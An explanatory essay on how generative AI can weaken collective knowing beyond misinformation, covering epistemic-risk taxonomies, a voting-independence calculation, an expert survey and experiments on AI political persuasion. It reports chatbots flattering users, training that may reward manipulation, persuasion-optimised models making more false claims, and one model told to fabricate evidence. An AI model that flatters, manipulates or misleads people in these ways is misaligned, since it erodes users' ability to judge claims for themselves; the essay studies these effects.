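# How generative AI affects collective knowing beyond misinformation

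## How can AI harm collective knowing without spreading falsehoods?

Collective knowing is a community's capacity to find out what is true, share it, test it and correct its mistakes. Courts, laboratories, newsrooms, encyclopedias and ordinary conversation all serve it. People now also use generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, to explain the news, summarise research and check claims. Public concern has mostly focused on false output, such as invented citations and fabricated photographs, but a community can become worse at knowing things even when nearly every answer its members receive is true. If they all turn to one source and stop looking for themselves, they will share its few mistakes, and nobody will be well placed to notice them.

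Researchers call such dangers epistemic risks ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) use the term for anything that threatens people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and maintain the sources they all rely on. They trace the danger from AI to persuasion and manipulation, people handing mental work over to machines, and feedback loops between people and AI. How much harm any of these could do depends on what a community needs in order to know things.

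### What a community needs

Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people pursue truth with one another's help, starts from the fact that everyone relies on what others tell them. Western philosophy, for most of its modern history, treated knowledge as something individuals achieve alone. Descartes trusted his own reasoning, and Locke denied that other people's opinions could amount to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* traces the field's most influential framework to Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1999 to judge social practices by how reliably they produce true beliefs. Goldman's test suits AI because it applies to practices rather than single statements. For example, we can ask whether the residents of a town where everyone consults the same chatbot end up with more true beliefs than before, and the answer does not depend only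 on how accurate the chatbot is.

Collective knowing depends first on reliable testimony. Nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so people rely on scientists, journalists and other experts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher John Hardwig. Philosophers disagree about when such reliance is reasonable. Followers of David Hume want independent grounds for trusting a speaker, while followers of Thomas Reid let the hearer believe unless there is some reason for doubt. Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony. Some say it does not, because they think of testimony as an act for which a speaker bears responsibility, while others would extend the concept to cover it. Responsibility matters in practice because a reporter who gets a story wrong can lose her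 reputation, and that threat helps keep human testimony honest.

Dependence on others also lets people specialise. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want to find the truth themselves might all work on the most promising problem, whereas scientists who want credit will spread out, because a neglected topic offers a better chance of being first. Kevin Zollman replied that people who love truth should be happy whoever finds it, and so don't need credit as an incentive. Either way, somebody has to do the work and make it public. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, Jason Burton and 27 colleagues warn in a 2024 article on collective intelligence that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, may take away people's motive to contribute to shared resources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer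 site for programmers.

Independent judgement matters because a copied opinion adds no information. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues described the information cascade. Suppose almost everyone in a group has private evidence that Nissan shares are a better buy than General Motors (GM) shares. The first buyer is one of the few with evidence for GM, and buys it. The second sees this, doubts her own evidence and buys GM too. The third sees two purchases and does the same. Each buyer acts sensibly and nobody lies, but the whole group soon owns GM, even though its members had ample evidence between them for Nissan.

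Zollman found a related effect in computer models of scientific communities, in which agents test rival theories and share the results with their neighbours. Communities whose members communicate more tend to do worse, because an early run of misleading results reaches everyone, and the community may settle on the inferior theory before anyone has tested the better one properly. Communities that keep testing rival theories for longer, even out of stubbornness, more often settle on the better one. A better-known result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, that randomly chosen problem-solvers tend to beat a team of top performers, has drawn heavy criticism, so the safer argument for variety is that it helps prevent premature agreement.

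Mistakes will still get through, so a community needs people who go back and find them. Scientists have little incentive to do this, because credit goes to new findings and rarely to replications. Conformity also gets in the way. In models by James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor, agents who want to fit in with their neighbours often withhold good evidence that contradicts the prevailing view. Burton's team raises a similar worry about AI. LLMs learn from text available online, so their answers may omit minority views and leave readers with a false sense that everyone agrees. Readers with that impression have less reason to speak up.

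Trusting good testimony is usually wise for an individual, but when everyone in a group trusts the same testimony, its members' judgments are no longer independent. Conor Mayo-Wilson and colleagues argue more generally that individuals can be rational while the group they form is irrational, and vice versa.

### Epistemic risk and misinformation

Misinformation consists of false or misleading claims in circulation, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and fact-checkers can deal with it one claim at a time. Epistemic risk concerns the process by which people come to believe things, which can deteriorate even when every claim passes a fact-check. For example, if a thousand students ask one chatbot about a disputed question in history, they may all receive the same accurate summary of the majority view. Students who would have read different books and argued about them then know the same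 things and have the same gaps.

The line between misinformation and other harms to collective knowing is not perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that misleading content need not be false, and some writers use the word "malinformation" for accurate material that somebody spreads in order to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues showed in a 2020 model that a propagandist can lead the public to the wrong conclusion by passing on a biased sample of real scientific results, each of which would pass a fact-check.

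It is just as common for falsehoods to spread without harming collective knowing. In a town with a good newspaper and argumentative residents, a false rumour may have died out by the evening, leaving the town no worse at knowing things. But a town that has lost the habit of checking will believe more rumours, so epistemic damage tends to lead to misinformation.

### How a chatbot is built, and who asks it

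Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers each time to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it further on examples of good answers. To write an answer, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats.

The next stage is preference training, in which people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they like better. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the LLM towards answers that score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters reward accuracy only as far as they can recognise it, and they also respond to clarity, confidence and an agreeable tone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore warns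 that such training may reward models for manipulating users, even if no developer intended it.

Researchers disagree about whether a system built in this way can be a source of knowledge. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, doubt it because, in their view, an LLM tracks patterns in text rather than truth, and a larger model only becomes more fluent and convincing. Marchal and colleagues draw on an older philosophical position, that a process can yield justified outputs if it tracks the truth reliably, whatever goes on inside it. Goldman's test supports this second position because it depends only on results. But the sceptics also point out a difference that remains even when a system is highly accurate. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents and leaves the user to compare them, whereas a chatbot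 returns one finished answer and makes comparison optional.

Use of generative AI is growing fast, but few people use it for news yet. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of generative AI tools for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six markets between 2024 and 2025. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, in an annual survey that covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is higher among the youngest respondents (17%) than the oldest (5%), and Press Gazette reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in the UK or the US. People who don't use chatbots still encounter AI-written text, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles.

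A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess the reliability of a news source, which hands over part of the checking as well as the finding. Across 27 markets, nearly half of those who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. They make up only 4% of all respondents, against 19% for search, largely because just 9% use chatbots for news. Chatbot users are also more likely than search users to say they click through to verify what they have read. All of these figures are self-reported, as the Reuters Institute cautions, and people tend to describe their habits generously.

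### The 101 people and their adviser

A small calculation shows how a good source can make each person better informed and the group worse. Suppose that 101 people each answer a yes/no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101, ≈ 0.98.

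On average 60.6 people will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number of people who are right falls about two standard deviations below average. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general theorem in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

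Now let all 101 people copy one adviser who is right 80% of the time. Every one of them improves, from 60% to 80%. The majority drops from 98% to 80%, because 101 copies of an answer contain no more information than one. The damage starts long before everyone copies:

| People who copy the adviser | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 21 | 64% | 86% |
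| 51 | 70% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Once 51 of the 101 voters copy the adviser, the adviser determines every result, however the other 50 vote. The group also loses a warning sign. Independent voters typically split about 61 to 40, which is a sign that the question is hard. If everyone copies, the vote is 101 to 0 whether the adviser is right or wrong.

The 98% depends on independence, equal competence and a decision by majority vote. Competence is the most fragile of these on hard questions. If misleading evidence lowers each person's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and an adviser would help greatly. Competence can also be unequal, and adding weaker members can lower the majority's reliability. Few communities settle facts by voting, so the majority here stands in for whatever process pools opinions, and better processes exist. When errors are independent,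 the best rule weights each opinion by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Under that rule, an adviser who is right 80% of the time gets about 3.4 times the weight of a person who is right 60% of the time, whereas universal copying gives the adviser 101 votes.

Copying helps the group when the adviser is right more than about 98% of the time. It also helps small groups, since with 15 people or fewer the independent majority does not reach 80%. An adviser can also outperform the majority more easily in practice than in the example, because real people's errors are never fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that voters who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three people who labelled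 the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independent judges of equal accuracy would be. For people judging emotions in video clips, and for forecasters of world events, the figure was 2.7 times.

An AI adviser that many people consult is a common cause of this kind, and a secret ballot does not protect against it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, because a single authoritative source is always available and people consult it privately. They may not realise that their neighbours' opinions came from the same source as their own. The forecasting data in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* give some support to the idea that a shared channel causes the harm. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were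 wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so this is only an association.

The same pattern can occur without outright copying. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses a mathematical model of opinions spreading through a network and finds that individual accuracy improves under a wide range of conditions that harm group accuracy. A survey that found users satisfied and better informed would not detect the group's loss of accuracy.

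People's influence on one another can improve a group's judgment, so they need not think in isolation. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, find that discussion before a vote usually improves the outcome, partly because it stops a group from counting the same widespread piece of evidence many times, though they identify four systematic exceptions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews some studies in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised. In discussion people exchange reasons, which can expose errors. When an adviser gives only an answer, the listener has much less information for spotting an error.

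AI help does not always make people err alike. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, had participants judge a set of cases without AI and compared each group's pooled accuracy with what it would have been if members' errors were independent. Participants who had never had AI help were right 77.8% of the time individually and 82.1% collectively, 5.3 points below the 87.4% expected with independent errors. Those who had used AI on earlier cases were right 87.7% of the time individually and 93.2% collectively, only 2.6 points below their own benchmark of 95.8%. Another group, which had received a reduced form of AI help during training, was right 82.4% of the time individually, but its pooled accuracy was 5.8 points below its benchmark, a slightly larger gap than the unaided group's.

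## How have researchers classified the risks?

AI help can make people's errors more alike in one setting and less alike in another, so developers and regulators can do little with a general warning about AI and knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to divide the danger into specific risks. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), an early attempt published a few months before ChatGPT, covers recommendation algorithms on social media, the mass production of convincing falsehoods, and tools that tailor their persuasion to each user. If many groups used such tools at once, the public could split into isolated "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them. People who noticed this might also stop trusting any source, even reliable ones.

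### Three mechanisms

Yang and 29 coauthors published a scheme in June 2026 that classifies the risks by how AI causes the harm.

They include both deliberate misuse and accidents in the category of persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or attitudes, by good means or bad. Manipulation bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, though scholars dispute where it begins. People can misuse AI for economic or political manipulation, to incite crime, to radicalise others or to escalate a conflict. The accidents include sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and harm to users' mental health.

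Cognitive offloading means using an external aid to do mental work you would otherwise do yourself. People have long done this with calculators and maps, but Yang and colleagues argue that offloading to AI is different in kind and puts people's thinking skills at risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can now hand over writing, summarising, evaluating and planning to one system. However, it discusses offloading as a risk to human agency and uses "epistemic risk" only for whether users evaluate AI output properly. A team that looked only for "epistemic" harms in this narrower sense would check whether users spot errors, but might never test whether they could still do the work alone after a year of using AI.

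A feedback loop is a cycle in which AI outputs influence people or data that later shape AI outputs. Yang and colleagues include loops among AI systems as well as between AI and people. They say these loops already drive homogenization, a fall in the variety of information, ideas or expression across a population. They say the loops could also lead to fragmentation, the division of a population into groups that no longer share facts or standards of evidence.

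All this is an argument about risk, not a prediction. Yang and colleagues claim that AI can cause a systemic decline in collective knowing, but they also think it could improve collective knowing more than any earlier tool, though not by default. Critics can challenge an argument about risk now, without waiting to see what happens, by showing that a mechanism is weak, rare or easy to correct. One objection is that societies adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues reply in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, that people may now have years rather than decades to adapt, and that AI may damage the institutions they would rely on to do so. That reply works only if the damage is large, which is the point in dispute.

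### Institutions, roles and the work of checking

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classify risks to government rather than to the individual mind. They describe government as a loop with three stages: citizens send in votes, petitions and comments (input), officials turn these into decisions (processing), and the public learns enough about the decisions to contest them (feedback). They list seven ways AI can break this loop.

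Two of the seven risks concern what citizens believe. Belief homogenization occurs when many people rely on a few similarly tuned models, which narrows the range of arguments in public debate. Belief reinforcement occurs when a personalised chatbot strengthens what each user already thinks. Two more concern overload. In a congested bureaucracy, officials face more submissions than they can read, and in an epistemic flood, plausible content becomes far easier to produce than to verify. Another two concern authority. Unauditable authority means that nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached an official decision, and normative centralization means that a government that buys a model also gets the developer's values. The last risk is power concentration, in which institutions that can replace people's labour and cooperation with AI have less reason to listen to those people.

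In their best example, an agency invites public comments and verifies the identity of everyone who writes. Officials have always taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once most people use AI to write their letters, such a letter no longer indicates either. The agency then misjudges what the public wants, even though every comment is admissible and there is no falsehood or fraud.

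He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, classify the risks by whether AI produces, mediates or receives information. As a receiver, a model can take in mistakes from what people write and pass them on to others. This role is easy to overlook because public argument is mostly about what chatbots say. He and colleagues also distinguish between the hidden influences that arise while developers build a model, the social dynamics that amplify those influences, and the eventual consequences.

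*Epistemic Destabilization* (Singh, 2025) studies peer review, expert validation and other institutional checks on new claims. It describes more claims than can be verified ("epistemic inflation"), a drift away from observed facts as systems take in synthetic material, and the decline of overloaded reviewers ("validation fatigue"). The article includes thresholds and tests that could prove the theory wrong, but it analyses no new data, so the theory remains a hypothesis.

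Marchal and colleagues, who write about AI agents that gather and produce knowledge, use three headings that look much like Yang's: distortion and manipulation, collective cognitive atrophy, and homogenization. In *AI and Epistemic Risk*, Hendrix (2024) interviews the media scholar John Wihbey, who looks instead at areas of public life, namely journalism, content moderation and polling. Wihbey worries that models learn from the past, while democracy depends on people bringing out knowledge and preferences that nobody has yet recorded.

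Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, who are sceptical of LLMs as sources of knowledge, describe a single condition, "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Work on epistemic justice focuses on who is harmed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that two people using the same interface can face unequal risks, because one has the expertise and access to compare sources while the other has to accept the answer as given.

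| Scheme | Divides by | Includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Mechanism | Persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, feedback loops | Has no heading for institutions or for who suffers most |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Stage of government | Seven failure modes, from homogenized beliefs to concentrated power | Knowledge outside politics; offloading has no heading of its own |
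| He and colleagues | AI's role | Producer, mediator and receiver of information | Whether AI's influence in a given role is good or bad |
| Singh | Strain on validation | Too many claims, drift from facts, tired reviewers | Private beliefs that nobody submits for review |
| Marchal and colleagues | Kind of damage | Distortion and manipulation, cognitive atrophy, homogenization | Has no separate heading for feedback loops |
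| Wihbey | Area of public life | Journalism, content moderation, polling | Private use |
| Epistemia | A single condition | Plausible language in place of evaluation | Overloaded institutions |
| *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* | Ability to check and correct | Unequal protection from the same errors | Errors that everyone shares |

### One voter and a flattering chatbot

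Suppose a voter leans towards supporting a ballot measure that would raise property tax to pay for a bus line. She asks a chatbot whether her reasons are sound. The chatbot praises her thinking and gives four accurate, well-written arguments for the measure, but none against it. She posts the answer under her own name without looking further.

In Yang's scheme, the flattery counts as persuasion and manipulation, and the user's failure to weigh the arguments herself counts as cognitive offloading. If a developer later trains a model on her post, that starts a feedback loop. One short episode can therefore involve all three mechanisms and not fit under a single heading.

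Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would recognise belief reinforcement in her chat. Their other categories are useful for describing group effects, but apply only when many people have similar chats. Thousands of voters with similar chatbots might post similar arguments (homogenization), or send them to the city's public consultation and overwhelm its staff (congestion).

In He's scheme, the chatbot received her opinion and produced an argument, and it also acted as a mediator if it searched the web and summarised what it found. The labels would be the same if it had told her she was wrong. Singh's reviewers are involved only if a journalist or fact-checker picks up the post, and then each of the four arguments passes. Epistemia explains why she stopped looking, since the answer read like the product of careful thought. For epistemic justice, it matters whether she has a friend in the transport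 department who could have told her what the chatbot omitted. Wihbey would ask what happens if a pollster rings the next day and records, as her opinion, something a chatbot helped to compose.

The case shows that Yang's scheme is the best of these for following a single user from asking a question to the consequences. Guzman's is better for a city council deciding what to do about its consultation.

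### What 272 experts ranked

A classification also limits what experts can rank. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had condensed them from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

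False or misleading information ranked fifth for severity, with a mean score of 3.44 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%) if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest-ranked risks scored 3.49, so the exact order at the top means little. With cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most:

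| Risk | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth on this measure but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may fear risks outside their own field more, or may care about things the severity scale leaves out. The second explanation fits overreliance well. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including death, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of knowledge or skill. The closest category is "toxic or malicious content", whose catastrophic level includes people's inability to discern facts. A five-year horizon also tends to lower the severity ratings of slow harms, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that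 experts may find gradual social change harder to picture than a security disaster.

The study's definitions leave a larger gap, because no category covers a public that receives accurate answers and becomes worse at checking them. The study defines "loss of consensus reality" as personalised misinformation trapping people in filter bubbles. It includes mental decline in its definition of "loss of human agency", and cultural sameness in that of "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". The study therefore gives a fair idea of how much experts fear AI falsehoods, but almost no idea of how much they fear the harms that Yang and colleagues added to the list.

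The panel has limits too. Its members are specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, some volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Yang and Casper are among the study's many co-authors, so the two projects are not fully independent.

### Objections to classifying

The most common complaint is that the categories overlap, as they did in the voter's case. Researchers also define the categories differently. Marchal and colleagues describe AI systems that report the news and other AI systems that absorb and spread those reports. They classify this as distortion and manipulation, while Yang's scheme would classify it as a feedback loop.

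Overlap between categories can decide how risks rank, though it does little harm when the categories are only used for description. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and experts who worry about the state of public information had to divide their choices between them. If Saeri and colleagues had merged the two, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many had picked both. Any share above 26.8% would have placed it ahead of weapons and cyberattacks as listed. Merging weapons with dangerous capabilities, which also overlap, could have restored the original order.

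Another complaint is that some categories name causes and others outcomes. The Delphi list ranks "competitive dynamics", the race between developers, alongside false information, which developers may help produce by rushing. Yang and colleagues treat homogenization as a result of feedback loops, while Marchal and colleagues treat it as a risk in its own right. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) treats persuasion as a mechanism, whereas *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed and colleagues, identifies six mechanisms that produce it: trust and rapport, human-like behaviour, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies and changes to the choices a person sees. Whether something counts as a cause depends on where the investigator starts. He and colleagues handle this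 best, because they list mechanisms, amplifiers and consequences separately.

A list of risks also leaves out benefits, so it cannot tell anyone whether to use AI. The voter may have learned something true about bus lines that she would never have looked up, but the table has no heading for that. Nor did the Delphi study examine the drawbacks of its precautions. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* instead describes dynamics that could improve or worsen people's understanding. It suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accuracy at all, which AI could encourage or discourage.

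The best reason to classify the risks is to separate causes that need different remedies, even when real cases mix them. Yang's scheme does this reasonably well. A developer could train the voter's chatbot not to flatter her, but she might still copy an honest answer without thinking. A page that showed the case against the bus line might make her think, but her post could still end up in a training set. Keeping AI-written text out of training data would break the loop, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from flattering her.

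These categories are not always distinct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends that systems link to evidence, indicate uncertainty, show conflicting information and let users report errors. Those features could both weaken one-sided persuasion and make answers easier to check, so a designer may not need to know which mechanism is at work.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply the practical test most directly by asking how each failure relates to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Congestion, flooding and concentrated power would persist even if every model behaved perfectly. Homogenization, reinforcement and normative centralization come partly from current alignment methods, so developers can reduce them only by giving something else up, such as some consistency in exchange for more varied answers. Unauditable authority falls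 between these two groups, because better research on explaining models would help but would not give outsiders access to a company's records. An agency with a flooded comment system therefore needs a way to verify that commenters are real people, and one worried about uniform thinking should buy from several AI providers.

By the same test, some distinctions may be unnecessary. Singh separates the oversupply of claims from the exhaustion of reviewers, but a journal that received fewer papers or hired more reviewers would relieve both. Drift from the facts needs a different remedy, because even a well-rested reviewer can approve a claim whose sources all trace back to AI-generated text.

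## How far can AI change people's beliefs when it is told to?

The voter who asked about the bus line heard only one side because her chatbot tended to agree with her, which nobody had planned. Suppose instead that a campaign group had set up the chatbot and told it to win her support for the tax. Researchers have staged conversations like this with tens of thousands of people, and the chatbots reliably change minds, at least for a while. It is much less clear how often this could happen outside paid studies.

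### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A doctor who talks a patient into finishing her antibiotics and a swindler who talks her into buying a fake cure are both persuading her. Only the swindler seems to be manipulating her, by bypassing her reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. In *Position*, a paper on AI and public deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) object to technologies that distort the information people need, limit their options without telling them, or press them toward a conclusion. They point out that a system could be completely open about how it works and still manipulate people.

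These tests are easy to apply to a lie but much harder to apply when every statement is true. If the chatbot gives the voter four accurate arguments for the bus line and leaves out its running costs, it has distorted the information she needs. But campaign leaflets are selective too, and few people would call them manipulative. The number of claims makes the judgement even harder, because a chatbot can write more in a few seconds than she could check in an afternoon. The extra claims are useful evidence if she can weigh them, but if she can't, their number alone may convince her that the case is strong.

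The experiments mostly measure how much people's opinions changed rather than how well people reasoned, so their results don't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with one of 19 LLMs, and rated it again. The model was told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement at the end.

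When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points. If two groups of voters would both have given a policy an average of 50 out of 100, an effect of this size would leave one group's average at nearly 61 and the other's at 50 after the conversations. That could happen if everyone in the first group moved by about ten points, or if a quarter of them moved by about forty and the rest not at all. A voter who moves from 25 to 35 still opposes the policy, so the result does not mean that one voter in ten changed sides.

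Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

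The team also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A large AI company that refuses to let its own chatbot run a propaganda campaign can't stop someone from running one with a small model on their own computer.

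Personalization had surprisingly little effect on persuasion, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener's weak points. Hackenburg's team gave some models the participant's initial rating and the reasons behind it, and in some cases nine further facts such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found in the US that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, Hackenburg's models had only survey answers to work with. A chatbot that had held private conversations with someone for a year would know far more about them, and we can infer little from these results about how persuasive it could be.

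Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The content of the conversations may explain the difference. Argyle's interactive messages aimed to get people to think the issue through for themselves, while Hackenburg's most persuasive chatbots gave them facts.

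Hackenburg's team compared eight persuasion strategies. Instructing the model to provide information worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks questions and listens without judging. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

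Some of the extra claims were false. Across all the conversations, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who started out opposed by 26.5 points. They estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

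The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of good ones.

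### Harris, Trump and a ballot measure

People often have firmer views about politicians than about policies, so changing their minds about candidates is a harder test of AI persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Each conversation had three rounds of messages, and the researchers instructed the model to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

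*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on the candidate's supporters. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points toward Trump.

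Lin's team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and ratings moved by about 10 points. Scientific American puts the number of participants at about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The effect also reached double digits in a smaller study of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, since most Americans had spent years forming an opinion of Trump by late 2024 and few can have thought as much about psychedelics.

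Shifts of 2 or 3 points in how people rate a candidate measure something different from shifts in votes. They look large next to the effect of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai note realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a Trump supporter who warms to Harris by 4 points out of 100 will usually still vote for Trump.

In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though all of them had instructions to be truthful. A campaign that trusts its chatbot to follow such instructions could therefore mislead voters without meaning to.

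### Against champions and canvassers

Campaigns already employ people to change minds, so AI matters more if it is more persuasive than they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which.

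The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers. The researchers compared each group with participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

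| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the best result for any human group, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

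Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is only an association, but together with the result of slowing the AI down, it suggests that the AI is more persuasive because it says more, not because it is more eloquent.

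Whether participants thought a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false, so participants could hardly have warned anyone else.

In the last experiment, participants talked to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say they think, though giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller decision than voting in an election.

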